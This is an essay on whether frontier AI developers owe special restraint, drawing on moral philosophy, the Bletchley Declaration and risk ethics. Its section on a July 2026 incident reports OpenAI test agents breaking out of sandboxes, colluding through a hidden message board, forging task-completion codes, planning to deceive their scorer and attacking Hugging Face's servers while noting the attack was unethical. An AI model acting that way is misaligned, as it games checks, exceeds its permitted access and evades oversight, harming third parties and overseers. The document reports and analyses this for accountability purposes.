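# Do Leading AI Developers Owe the World Special Restraint, and What Would It Take to Trust Them?

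## What the question is and who it concerns

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Their models write software and help to prove theorems, and the same abilities let a model find and exploit security flaws in other people's computers. Some of the companies warn of much worse. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Lawyers include almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the phrase proves little about what the company expects, though few other businesses would think of including it.

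Harm on that scale would fall mostly on people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the company that caused it. The two questions are therefore whether such a company owes the rest of the world a kind of restraint that other companies do not, and what would justify believing it when it promises to hold back.

### The companies and their decisions

Two American companies lead in AI at the end of 2026: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post comparing the two, put their best public models level at about 174 on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind, is close behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the same index in October, level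 with one of Anthropic's top models at the time. The order below the top two changes from month to month. In early September, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked Google behind both Meta and xAI, which it lists as SpaceXAI.

The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot (the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which estimated that a lag of three to six months could grow to nine.

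A company nine months behind still belongs on the list for this report's purposes. Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between their unreleased models, but if it is also nine months, a Chinese developer would reach in about April 2027 the level OpenAI had reached in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's servers.

Each of these companies makes four decisions that affect everyone else: when to start a training run, how to use the resulting model internally, whether to release it and to whom, and what to disclose when something goes wrong.

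Starting a training run is the least visible of these and in one respect the most open-ended. According to Parekh's summary of an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, new abilities have appeared in successive models without anyone knowing in advance when they would. Once a model exists, staff can use it for research, coding and tests long before the public hears of it, even if it is never released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than anything on sale. They said people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

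OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together released about one major model a week in 2026. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in a Hindi newspaper, counts 44 up to 18 November. Developers decide both whether to release a model and who can use which version. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.2 for everybody, and Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, mainly for organisations that pass its verification programmes.

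The law leaves most of this to the companies. As of April, the US federal government required no transparency from them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). California and the European Union have some reporting rules, and China requires companies to register public chatbots before launch, but none of the three requires developers to get permission for a training run.

### What the main terms mean

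A *special responsibility* is an obligation that a particular agent has, beyond what everyone owes, because of what it has done, can do, knows or has promised. For example, any walker who passes a smouldering campfire ought to do something about it, but the camper who lit it ought to stay until it is out, and is not excused because other walkers were nearer.

*Restraint* here means choosing not to train, internally use or release a model, or doing so later or more slowly, because of the risk to others. Releasing a model three months late to protect people is restraint, but releasing it late only because it wasn't ready is not. The delay looks the same from outside in both cases.

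A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass death or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. It is like the risk from a dam above a town. In most years the roads kill more people than the dam does, but if the dam fails, the town is gone for good. The threshold for catastrophe is partly a choice. An AI safety bill that Anthropic proposed applies from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware. One bad plane crash would pass that threshold, which is far below the "existential" harm in the prospectus.

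*Reliance* is counting on someone to act in a certain way, whatever their reason. A shopkeeper with a camera over the till relies on customers not to steal because they know they are being filmed. *Trust* is a narrower kind of reliance that depends on someone's commitment or good will and leaves one open to being let down. Someone who gives a neighbour the house key for a fortnight trusts the neighbour and would feel betrayed if the neighbour misused it, whereas the shopkeeper would only have miscalculated if a customer stole. If a developer holds a model back for fear of lawsuits, outsiders may be able to rely on it for as long as the threat of lawsuits lasts. They need trust when the developer's word is the only thing preventing a release.

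*Assurance* is evidence and argument, which outsiders can check, that a stated harm is sufficiently unlikely. For example, a surveyor's report that a roof is sound, with photographs and damp readings that a second surveyor could repeat, is assurance, while the seller's promise alone is not. Assurance covers only the stated harm, so a clean report on the roof doesn't show that the wiring is safe.

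### Three separate questions

People who argue about AI companies often treat three questions as one: whether a company has a duty to hold back, whether it will honour that duty, and whether outsiders can know if it will.

All three appear in Mills's article. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training, which amounts to accepting a fairly wide duty. Several employees at frontier companies told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety, which is a doubt about whether the companies will do what they should. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed for security reasons. Readers have to rely on unnamed sources and company spokespeople for all of this, and they have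 no way to check what either group says.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A critic who documents a broken promise gives good reason to doubt the next promise, but no reason to doubt that the duty exists. A company might hold back faithfully for years without outsiders being able to tell its restraint from luck or a shortage of chips. An audit might establish that a model is safe enough to release without settling whether it would have been wrong to release it unaudited. It is a mistake to answer one question as if it were another, as a company does when it responds to doubts about its conduct by restating how seriously it takes its responsibilities.

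### The responsibility that governments have affirmed

Governments have already said that leading AI developers bear a special responsibility. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint text at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirms that actors developing frontier AI "have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", especially systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". The summit chair's statement, which the UK government also published, repeats the phrase about responsibility.

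The wording closely fits the definition of a special responsibility. The governments first gave everyone, from states to universities, a part in AI safety, and then gave the developers a stronger responsibility. They also partly explained why, writing of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and of capabilities that are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them.

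The declaration, however, is a political statement with no means of enforcement. As ways of meeting the responsibility, the governments list safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures", but they do not mention leaving a model untrained or unreleased. They only "encourage" developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency", and they name no companies. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) takes the responsibility to fall mostly on well-resourced technology companies, together with the governments of the countries that house them. The declaration is therefore evidence that a wide range of states, including rivals, accept that developers carry a heavier burden on safety, but it leaves open what justifies that burden and whether it includes restraint.

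### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents.

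Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Agents stuck on these tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and about 1,200 of them came to use it as a message board. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the codes that marked a task as solved. But they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject a forged code, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to find material there on how the scorer worked. The investigators found that agents had recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task, but had joined in anyway.

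OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of this, but keeping it in-house did not protect Hugging Face.

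OpenAI investigated the incident itself, with the security firm CrowdStrike among its advisers. It also gave access to three outsiders, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. These three, Wijk and colleagues, worked on site for six days without pay and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier episodes in training. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from their report, but they state that this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

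OpenAI found that its agents had been leaving each other notes since May. An internal team had seen an agent doing this and had also seen agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Axios reported that some training runs had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", and it paused some of its work on models while it reviewed its safety practices. Axios also reported that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said some of their models had hacked real-world systems too, during testing before release.

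### Why outsiders had neither a say nor much knowledge

No one outside OpenAI, including Hugging Face, took part in the decision to run these tests with safeguards off. The model was not on the market, so customers, independent testers and regulators had no product to examine or object to. The warnings of May and June stayed inside the company until it published its report in late August.

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the breach of its systems but still did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and named itself publicly on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,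 companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and he was probably right, but for most of a week he could not have known which company to ask about the breach.

In early July, even the OpenAI leaders in charge of detecting incidents did not know of the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen it in use. A company in that position can be honest and still misinform outsiders. This is part of the case for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees.

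Since then the public has learned a little more about unreleased models, mostly because the companies chose to disclose it. In November OpenAI published a chart of how well its models predict the next piece of text, a rough measure of general ability on which a lower score is better. Parekh estimates from the chart that OpenAI's best public model scores about 0.76 and an unreleased one about 0.73. Each company measures this on its own data, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement or compare it across companies. More information is needed after an incident. METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or tried to deceive people, and which training runs reinforced the behaviour. It estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

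## Whether a frontier developer owes more than other companies do

Governments at Bletchley affirmed that frontier developers bear a stronger responsibility for safety, without fully explaining why. The reason matters because people can agree that somebody should prevent a disaster and still leave it to one another. In *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, Miller (2007) cites studies showing that the more bystanders there are when someone collapses in the street, the less likely any of them is to help. Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, describes two solutions. Someone with authority, such as a police officer, can assign tasks, or the bystanders can share a norm about who should take the lead.

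*Distributing States' Duties* (Collins 2016) lists six candidates for that norm: a person may owe help because they caused the bad situation, it counts as the outcome of their choices even if they did nothing blameworthy, they are to blame for it, they are especially able to remedy it, they benefit from it, or they belong to the same community as the sufferer. Shared community does little to distinguish an AI company from anyone else. Superior knowledge and having made a promise do more, so they should be added to the list here.

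Most of this literature is about who should relieve existing suffering. The worst harms from AI have not happened, so the main question is what a developer must do beforehand.

### Creating the danger

Anyone who creates a danger to others ought to keep it from harming them, and to put things right if it does. The best-known version of this principle is "polluter pays" in climate ethics, which holds that countries that emitted more greenhouse gas should pay more to deal with the result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* explains. A frontier developer is in a similar position because the particular danger from a model does not exist until the developer trains it.

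This makes the duty stricter than a duty to rescue. Miller notes that people are usually thought to have a duty to pull a drowning stranger from a river only when they can do so without much risk or sacrifice. He finds it helpful to suggest that rescuers should accept the sort of risk they already run in daily life, by driving or crossing the road. But this limit does not apply to someone who is about to push a stranger in. When a developer says that holding a model back would cost it billions, it is claiming a rescuer's exemption for something closer to pushing. The comparison is inexact because the developer creates a chance of harm, and some chances are small enough to be permissible.

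Frontier developers can hardly plead ignorance, since several have published warnings about their own products. Their position differs from that of countries before 1990, which critics of the polluter-pays principle say did not widely know that their emissions could change the climate. Developers can more plausibly say that someone else does the damage, for example a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank. But Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI companies should carry the same responsibility for misuse as nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm by third parties if they failed to put adequate security in place.

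It is harder to say who created a danger when many have contributed to it. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, calls this the disentanglement problem, because nobody can work out how much each participant in a complex system added. This is a serious objection to blaming any one company for the general speed of AI progress, which also depends heavily on published research, chipmakers and rival companies. The objection is much weaker for a particular model, because one company decided to train it and chose who could use it.

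So far, a developer's duty is an ordinary one. The owner of a dam has the same duty, and owes more care than the owner of a pond because more people live downstream. A developer cannot meet this duty simply by matching its rivals' precautions. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932 about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it.

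### Whether a company can owe anything

Some philosophers doubt that a company can have moral duties. They say that a company has no feelings or conscience, and that "OpenAI did wrong" is only shorthand for "some people at OpenAI did wrong."

Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for what counts as a company decision, and that this structure turns the acts of individuals into something the company does for its own reasons. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit set three conditions for holding any agent responsible: it faces a choice between better and worse options, it can understand the evidence about them, and it has enough control to act on its judgement. He argued that companies can meet all three.

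Part of Pettit's case is that a group's judgement can differ from that of every member. Suppose three directors agree that they should hold back a model only if it is dangerous, a delay would reduce the danger, and the company can afford the delay.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Would a delay help? | Can we afford it? | Hold it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
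| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on whether to release the model, they release it unanimously, even though the board collectively accepts all three reasons that should have stopped them. If they vote on each reason and act on the results, the company withholds the model, even though every director favours release. The company's decision therefore depends on how it organises its reasoning, and someone has to be responsible for that.

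Pettit also gives a practical reason for holding companies responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge and 193 people died. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the courts did not find individuals enough at fault to punish them in proportion to the harm. If only individuals can be responsible, people can organise themselves so that nobody is. Something similar happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, when different members of staff each saw only some of the warning signs. Each of them may have only a small failing to answer for, but the company had all the information and could have put it together.

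A sceptic may still insist that only people have duties. Even then, little changes for developers, because the duties fall on directors, managers and staff according to their part in the decision. Blaming only the company would be a mistake, since its leaders may deserve blame too.

### Knowing more than anyone else

Someone who knows of a danger that others cannot see should act on that knowledge or share it. A doctor who recognises the early signs of an epidemic has a duty that her neighbours lack, even if she can treat the sick no better than they can. Lawyers apply a related idea when deciding what care was reasonable. Kierans and colleagues argue that the standard for AI should reflect expert knowledge of the potential risks.

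Developers see their models' test results months before anyone else, and may be the only ones ever to see them, so they owe prompt warning as well as care. OpenAI had a duty to tell outsiders that its test agents were getting onto the internet, whether or not it intended any harm.

If a company's duty grows with what it knows, the company has a reason not to look for risks. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, where governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Companies should therefore be held responsible for what they ought to have found out. A developer could not then reduce its duty by skipping a test for dangerous abilities, because it should have known what the test would have shown.

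Nobody fully understands these systems, including their developers. Developers may also cite this in their defence, but it is a reason to slow down and does not excuse going ahead.

### Being able to prevent the harm

In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), Miller examines what he calls the capacity principle, that responsibility should go to whoever is best able to fulfill it. On this principle, if a child is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the beach should go in. Miller objects that "able" mixes up how effective someone would be with how much of a burden acting would place on them. The strongest swimmer may also be the most frightened. If she is only slightly stronger than the next person and the rescue would burden her far more, it is not obvious that she should go.

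In the philosophy blog post *The Capacity to Aid*, Ballivian (2019) rejects the second part. He imagines two people equally able to save the child, one in a swimsuit and one in work clothes that the water will ruin. He thinks both have the same capacity and an equally strong obligation. On his view, fear matters only if it makes the rescue less likely to succeed.

If cost counts against capacity, an AI start-up that would go bankrupt by delaying its only product has less of a duty to delay than Google, which can live on its advertising revenue. If only effectiveness counts, the two have the same duty. Miller seems right that there should be limits on what a person must sacrifice to rescue others. But a poor company has no more right than a rich one to endanger strangers, so cost should count for less when the company itself would be creating the danger.

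A developer can prevent harm from its unreleased model more easily than anyone else can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly writes that AI developers, and the societies that govern them, can do a great deal to make the technology more or less dangerous. He says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. It is hard to hold that view and deny that developers have a special responsibility, and Amodei does not deny it. But he also argues that a careful company can reduce the total risk by building AI and drawing its rivals towards better practice. That argument depends on what the rivals do, which the section on competition discusses.

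If the capacity to help were enough to create a duty, it would create more duties than most people accept. A frontier developer's engineers could perhaps prevent thousands of deaths by working on malaria, but few people think that AI companies must therefore drop everything else. Capacity is more convincing as a way of choosing who should act among people who already have some connection to the problem.

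Governments also have great capacity, and many people think protecting the public is their job. A government can bind every company in its territory, and voters can remove it. Miller himself gives states the primary responsibility for protecting human rights. Defenders of the companies can fairly add that executives have no mandate to make public policy.

But a state's duty to protect people does not give anyone else permission to endanger them, just as a lack of police does not make burglary acceptable. Miller also describes a "protection gap", in which people can legitimately demand protection and everyone who might provide it can legitimately refuse because of the burden. In AI, the gap exists simply because developers don't need government approval for a training run and officials often don't know what a company's unreleased models can do. As long as that is so, the state's responsibility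 does little to reduce the developer's. If a government set adequate limits and could enforce them, a developer could reasonably leave more of the judgement to it, but would still have a duty to tell it the truth.

### Having others at one's mercy

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that most special duties arise from vulnerability. Parents have duties to their children, and doctors to their patients, because children and patients are vulnerable to what parents and doctors choose. He extends this to strangers, since many more people are vulnerable to our choices than we have ever made promises to. In *Vulnerability*, a review of a later collection of essays, Tronto describes his argument as consequentialist, meaning that it judges conduct by its results, and says he first used it to justify public spending on welfare.

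*The Vulnerability Principle*, a commentary on the book, breaks vulnerability into four parts: who is vulnerable, to whom, in which of their interests, and through what power. In July 2026 Hugging Face was vulnerable to OpenAI because the security of its servers depended on how closely OpenAI chose to confine its test agents. Naming all four parts is more precise than saying that "everyone is vulnerable to AI". Hugging Face, for example, was not vulnerable in the same way to Anthropic's decisions that week.

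The main rival to Goodin's view is voluntarism, which holds that people take on special duties by choosing to, as when they sign a contract. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* explains that this is the usual view of business and professional duties. On this view, a developer owes special care to its customers and employees, but owes strangers only what everyone owes them, which includes not recklessly endangering them. Voluntarism would therefore relieve a developer of duties to look after strangers, but would leave most of its duty to hold back a dangerous model.

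It is also hard to decide when people are vulnerable enough for the principle to apply. The commentator on Goodin reserves it for people under an actual threat, such as a child struggling in a lake, and excludes a child walking quietly on the shore, although either might drown. A developer could say that the public is like the child on the shore. That comparison fits a developer less well than a passer-by, who has no reason to follow every child near water, because the developer's next decision may be what puts the public in danger. People who cannot foresee that decision or avoid its effects already depend on whoever makes it.

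### Profiting, and what managers owe shareholders

Those who gain from an activity should bear its costs, a view known in climate ethics as the beneficiary-pays principle. Iwaki quotes the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that rich countries should take on environmental burdens at least as large as the unfair advantage they gained. Similarly, a developer and its investors keep the revenue from a model while people who never bought it share the risk. That is a good reason to make the company pay for safety research, insurance and compensation.

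Profiting from AI is a weaker reason for restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that people often cannot avoid benefiting from something. That objection does not apply to an AI company, which set out to make money. But many others also benefit, including millions of users, and a developer that lost money on a dangerous model would owe the public just as much care. Profit is more useful for deciding who should pay than for deciding who should hold back.

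In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that managers are employees of the shareholders, and that their duty is to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom, without deception. In his view, a manager who spends company money on a public good is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either. Friedman applied this argument to more than charity. One of his examples was spending more on pollution control than the law required or the company's interests justified.

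A better answer to Friedman is that managers cannot get from shareholders a right the shareholders do not have. If I may not store explosives next to a school, I cannot hire someone to do it for me, and a thousand of us cannot gain that right by forming a company. Friedman's argument also works best when lawmakers have already set roughly the right limits, or can set them after seeing what went wrong. They can often do this with pollution, but they may get no second attempt after a catastrophe, and they have barely begun to set limits on frontier training.

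Friedman's worry about unelected managers is still a good reason to object to executives who decide on their own what the world needs, including those who decide it needs their model soon.

### A promise to humanity

Some developers have said that they owe more than this. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put another person's interests before their own, and few companies have claimed such a duty to everyone alive. Anthropic calls itself a public benefit corporation dedicated to building AI that is steerable, interpretable and safe, and OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation. Amodei has also pledged that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

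Philosophers disagree about whether declarations like these bind anyone. A promise normally has a recipient, who can accept it, refuse it or later release the person who made it. Humanity has not accepted OpenAI's promise, and it has no way to release the company or to dismiss it as a client can dismiss a lawyer. The declaration is even weaker in law. Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the public benefit against shareholders' returns, but under its statute this duty gives members of the public no claim on the directors.

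T. M. Scanlon's account of promising, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is less lenient toward the companies. He holds that a promise binds mainly because the person making it has knowingly led someone else to count on something, and that person wants the assurance. Many identifiable people fit this description. Researchers chose OpenAI over better-paid jobs partly because of its mission, donors gave it money when it was a charity, and officials may have been slower to regulate companies that had promised to regulate themselves. Most of humanity has never heard of the Charter and cannot be counting on it. The promise therefore binds, but if OpenAI breaks it, the people with the clearest complaint are a small fraction of those it was addressed to.

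A president who swears to serve the whole country is bound by the oath even though few citizens individually accepted it, because she gained power by taking it. Similarly, a developer that attracts talent, money and political goodwill by promising to serve humanity cannot later dismiss the promise as rhetoric. It also loses most of Friedman's defence, because anyone who invested after 2018 could read what the managers had said they would put first.

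The wording limits how much such promises add. "Humanity" has conflicting interests, and the Charter leaves OpenAI to weigh them. Amodei's undertaking depends on what Anthropic comes to believe, and outsiders can rarely prove that a company believed something and carried on regardless. If promises were the main source of a company's duties, the company that promised least would, perversely, owe least. It is better to treat promises as adding to duties that companies already have. DeepSeek and xAI have the same duty as OpenAI not to endanger people, whatever they have promised, and OpenAI has further obligations because of what it said.

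### When the grounds lead to different agents

Miller's essay addresses cases in which the person who caused a harm, the person who profits from it and the person best able to stop it are three different people. He starts from the conviction that it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so somebody must be responsible. Brooks examines this conviction in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* and quotes it elsewhere. Miller treats each ground for responsibility as a connection between the sufferer and a possible helper. If only one person has any connection, that is enough to make them responsible. If several do, we compare how strong their connections are. Miller offers no fixed ranking, so this is a matter of judgement in each case.

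Brooks objects that the theory can excuse the party at fault. If a rich and capable bystander has the stronger overall connection to the suffering, the state that caused it may not have to remedy it. Similarly, a government might repair the damage from a cyberattack involving AI simply because it is able to, and the developer would pay nothing. But one agent can repair the damage while another pays for it. Capacity is a good guide to who should act first, while causing the harm and profiting from it are better guides to who should pay in the end.

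The theory is easier to apply before a release than after one. Before a release, the company creating the danger also knows the most about it and can prevent it most easily, and strangers' safety depends on what the company decides. These connections reinforce each other, and because nearly all of them apply to the same company, there is no need to rank them in a fixed order.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young's work is more useful for harms that many people produce together without any of them clearly doing wrong. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), she argues that obligations of justice arise from the social processes that connect people, even across borders. Her model case is the clothing industry, in which ordinary shoppers help sustain sweatshops. According to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), these shoppers have done nothing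 morally wrong in buying clothes, but they share a political responsibility to struggle against the injustice.

Young suggested four considerations to help people decide what to do about a shared responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises:

- **Power:** how far someone can change the process. In AI this draws attention to chipmakers and cloud companies as well as developers.
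- **Privilege:** how easily someone can absorb the cost of change. A senior researcher with several job offers can refuse a project more easily than a contractor can.
- **Interest:** how much someone stands to gain from change. Young includes victims here, so the public has some responsibility to press for protection, unless the cost to them would be extreme.
- **Collective ability:** whether people already belong to a group that can act, such as a union, a professional body or a group of shareholders.

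Young's model fits the general race to build more capable AI rather well. It would describe the Hugging Face attack poorly, since one company ran the tests and missed the warnings. Developers have an interest in calling every failure a shared industry problem, but Young's model should not be used to support this, because it adds responsibilities for other people without removing any from whoever did the particular harm.

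### Dividing responsibility for one harmful release

Suppose a developer finds, two weeks before a launch, that users can trick its new model into writing software that disables hospital computers. Fixing this would take three months. The chief executive launches on schedule, a gang uses the model to write such software, and hospitals in four countries lose their systems for a week. Patients die as a result. The gang is guilty of the attack, but the remaining responsibility still has to be divided among the others involved.

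| Ground | Who carries most of the weight | Who comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the danger | Developer | Employees who pushed for the launch |
| Superior knowledge | Developer | Employees who saw the test results |
| Capacity to prevent the release | Developer | Government |
| Capacity to limit the damage | Developer and cloud provider | Government |
| Others' vulnerability | Developer | Government |
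| Profit | Developer and investors | Cloud provider |
| Promise | Developer, if it made one | Anyone who vouched for it |

The developer bears most of the responsibility on nearly every ground, and would under any plausible ranking of those grounds. It should have delayed the launch. Now it should cut off the gang's access, warn other hospitals at once and pay a large part of the damages. An exact percentage would be falsely precise, for the reason Iwaki gives.

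Investors did not choose the launch date and probably knew nothing of the flaw. They mainly owe money, paid out of their gains. They owe more if they pressed the company to launch early, or appointed directors on the understanding that it always would. They can no longer easily plead general ignorance of the risks if the company mentioned existential risk in its prospectus.

An employee's share of the responsibility depends on what she knew and could do. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, imagines himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, horrified after Hiroshima that he had "some small share of the responsibility". An engineer who found the flaw and reported it clearly has done most of what she owed. If her managers launch anyway, she may have to object more loudly or resign. Saunders resigned. He says that under OpenAI's leaving agreements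 at the time, people who criticised the company could lose shares worth millions. OpenAI later took steps to withdraw those terms. When a company makes speaking out so expensive, its staff can reasonably be asked to do less, and the company takes on more of the responsibility.

The *cloud provider* rents out the computers on which the model runs. It did not design the model and, unless someone told it, had no reason to suspect this flaw, so before the launch it owed little beyond ordinary care. Once the attack is under way it owes more, because it may be able to shut the model down within minutes if the developer refuses. Some cloud companies have also invested billions in the developers they serve, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and they bear an investor's share of the responsibility as well.

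The government failed to guard against a danger it did not create, and how serious that failing is depends on what it knew. If the developer hid the test results, the government's main fault is that it never required companies to disclose them. If officials saw the results and did nothing, they share the blame for the deaths. In either case, the government has to help the hospitals immediately, whoever pays later, and then change the rules, since no one else can change them for every company.

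The division changes if the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could download and run it. Meta and several of the Chinese companies have released models this way. The cloud provider can then stop only the copies on its own machines, and the developer can't recall the rest. The developer can do almost nothing to limit the damage after the attack, but that doesn't excuse it, because it chose to give up that control. It owed the extra care before publication, while it still had the only copy.

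## How much risk a developer may impose on people who have not agreed to it

Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. A rule against all risk to others would forbid driving and most other things people do. But that doesn't mean some people may endanger everyone else whenever they stand to gain enough. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what can override it. Philosophers offer four main answers that could apply to a frontier developer: the total benefit, payment to the people at risk, a justification each of them could accept, or a fair exchange.

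### Maximising expected benefit

One way to decide is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the act with the highest total. This works well for decisions that affect many separate events. In Hansson's example, the expected number of road deaths in a region is 400 a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. Making them compulsory will actually save about 100 people a year, because random variation averages out over so many accidents.

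Good and bad luck do not average out over many decisions when a single event can kill everyone. Hansson gives nuclear war as a case that no number of other good decisions could offset. Someone who maximises expected benefit can still take such events seriously, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected 80 million deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused. But they would have to accept the risk if the expected benefits outweighed those deaths.

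The method also leaves out who bears the risk. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so under the method the manager should send him in. Hansson thinks a reasonable person could refuse to impose so high a risk on one man. Under the same method, large enough gains for an AI company's investors and users could justify endangering a farmer who has never used a computer, even if she gets nothing in return.

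### Rights and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick held that people have rights that others may not violate for the sake of a larger total benefit. In the fourth chapter, he asks how likely a violation must be before imposing the risk is itself a violation, and he saw that any cut-off would look arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights set no minimum for harms that are sure to happen, so they can't easily set one for harms that might not.

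Nozick's partial solution was to allow some risky acts if those who perform them compensate the people they harm, and to forbid acts that would leave everyone afraid. Someone who spends years fearing an attack suffers even if it never comes, and compensating the actual victims doesn't help her. He added that people who forbid a risky activity may owe compensation to those they stop. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes how he applied this to people who enforce their own rights by force. A dominant protection agency may stop them because they endanger others, but it has to compensate them. An AI company might claim compensation on the same grounds if a government stopped a training run. Its claim would be weak, since Nozick was mainly concerned with ordinary activities, such as driving, that people can't give up without a serious disadvantage.

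A developer can't compensate anyone after a model kills everyone, and paying people in advance would cost an enormous amount. American economists often value a life at about $10 million, based on how much money people accept in exchange for taking small risks. At that rate, each American would be owed $100,000 for a 1% risk of death. That is about $34 trillion in total, more than the US economy produces in a year. Many people would also refuse to accept a 1% risk of their children dying at any price. The rights view therefore rules out a 1% risk fairly clearly, but it leaves open how small a risk would have to be to be permissible.

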